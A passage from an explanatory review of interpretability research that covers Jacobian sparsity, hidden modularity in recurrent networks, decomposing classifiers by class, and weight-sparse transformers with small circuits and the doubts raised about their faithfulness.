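| Size of minor | Total number | Effective number before training | Effective number after training |
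|---|---|---|---|
| 1 by 1 (single entries) | 96 | 58 | 18 |
| 2 by 2 | 1,488 | 663 | 37 |
| 3 by 3 | 4,960 | 1,794 | 27 |

None of the minors was exactly zero at any tested point, before or after training. These Jacobians stayed completely dense by a count of nonzero entries, while their effective size fell sharply. The sparsity is among combinations of hidden units and inputs, and the function still depends on all three inputs.

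Concentration peaked when the network explained about 85% of the variance, then declined slightly while accuracy continued to rise. Part of the concentration came from hidden units whose input weights had become negligible, about 13 of the 32 near the peak. Training also raised concentration in a network with only eight hidden units, but by less, and that network explained just 60% of the variance.

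These counts come from the full Jacobian, so they involve no approximation. But they don't measure how accurate an explanation based on only the largest minors would be, and networks with three inputs provide little evidence about language models.

### Modules that individual neurons don't show

A network can also look tangled when examined neuron by neuron but separate into parts in another basis. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, looked for such parts in recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time. The networks had learned 11 tasks from neuroscience, such as responding in the direction opposite a stimulus or choosing the stronger of two stimuli.

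For this pair of tasks, Saha and colleagues searched for two separate sets of coordinates, one for each task. They first used individual units, then allowed a rotation of the axes, and finally allowed a more general linear change of basis. They set each set of coordinates to zero and measured the damage to both tasks. Their double-dissociation index is high if removing each set harms its own task and spares the other. They compared networks with two nonlinear functions, softplus (a smooth version of ReLU) and tanh:

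| Coordinates used | Softplus network | Tanh network |
|---|---|---|
| Individual units | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| After a rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| After a general linear change | 0.70 | 0.47 |

The tanh network shows no modules for these tasks at the level of units, but a change of basis reveals a partial separation. The change is reversible, so it loses no information. However, an index of 0.47 means the separation is far from clean, even though this pair is a favourable case because the two tasks share no computational steps.

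Saha and colleagues report similar separation in pretrained models, between content and style in images and between meaning and grammar in sentences. Their main test, however, looked at each item's nearest neighbours. For images, they checked whether the neighbours in one set of coordinates shared the image's content and whether those in the other set shared its style. This shows that the two kinds of information can be read separately. It is weaker evidence that the model computes with them separately. Testing that would require changing one and checking the effect on the other.

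Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026), in *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks*, define a test for splitting a classifier into smaller networks, each responsible for some of the classes. The smaller networks must differ enough from one another, and their combined answer must match the original's near its decision boundary, where a small change to the input can change the predicted class. Ordinary accuracy could hide failures near the boundary. If 2% of inputs lie there and the split network disagrees with the original on half of them, the two can still agree on 99% of all inputs.

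Language Transformers mostly passed this test, while image models often failed. Even a successful split isn't an exact copy, because the test allows a chosen amount of disagreement near the boundary. Lee and colleagues suggest that many visual tasks have intrinsic barriers to decomposition, but their experiments can't rule out the simpler explanation that their method failed to find a good split. Splitting by class is also only one way to divide a network, and image models may have parts that every class shares, such as edge detectors.

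### Training networks to be sparse

Developers can train a network with few connections instead of looking for a sparse description of a dense one. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues did this at OpenAI in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). After each training step they kept the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero, gradually reducing the number they kept. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

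The models were trained on Python code. Gao and colleagues tested them on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that reached an average loss of 0.15 with every other part of the model fixed at its average value. That loss corresponds to giving the correct token a probability of about 86%. Circuits in the sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted code equally well overall. Lower losses were possible but required larger circuits.

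One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections, few enough to describe in full:

1. One neuron in the first layer detects an opening quotation mark of either kind.
2. Another neuron is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
3. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the string, where the model predicts the matching mark.

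The main components of this circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses only 9 of them. The components may therefore have other functions.

Another circuit helps determine how many brackets the model closes at the end of a list. It estimates how deeply the list is nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute this average and cause mistakes. Both the full sparse model and dense models of similar ability made these mistakes. Predicting a new failure makes the explanation more convincing than if it only fit the examples used to find it.

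However, sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of similar ability. With the total number of weights fixed, setting more of them to zero made circuits smaller but made the model worse at predicting code. Making the model wider while keeping the same number of nonzero weights made circuits smaller and predictions better. But Gao and colleagues struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they don't expect sparse models to match the efficiency of dense ones. They chose the three circuits they studied in detail because the circuits seemed simple, and each took a researcher about a day.

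To explain an existing dense model, researchers trained a sparse model alongside it, with learned maps between the two models' internal states. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and mapped that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to use the other mark. A second example, involving the end of a line of code, worked less well. These are early results from a four-layer model.

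Small circuits may also misrepresent how a sparse model works. A follow-up, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (2026), replicated the main results but found evidence that the circuits don't match the model's real computations. The search for a circuit favors any small set of parts that performs the task, even if the full model performs it differently. Gao and colleagues consider replacing parts with averages an imperfect test and call for stricter ones.

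*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines single weights instead of whole circuits. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse Transformers can be explained individually, a far larger fraction than in dense models. Zero weights need no explanation. But one weight can take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each, so explaining the weights one at a time doesn't show how they work together. Merry and colleagues raised the same objection to explaining a regression with 10,000 terms one coefficient at a time.
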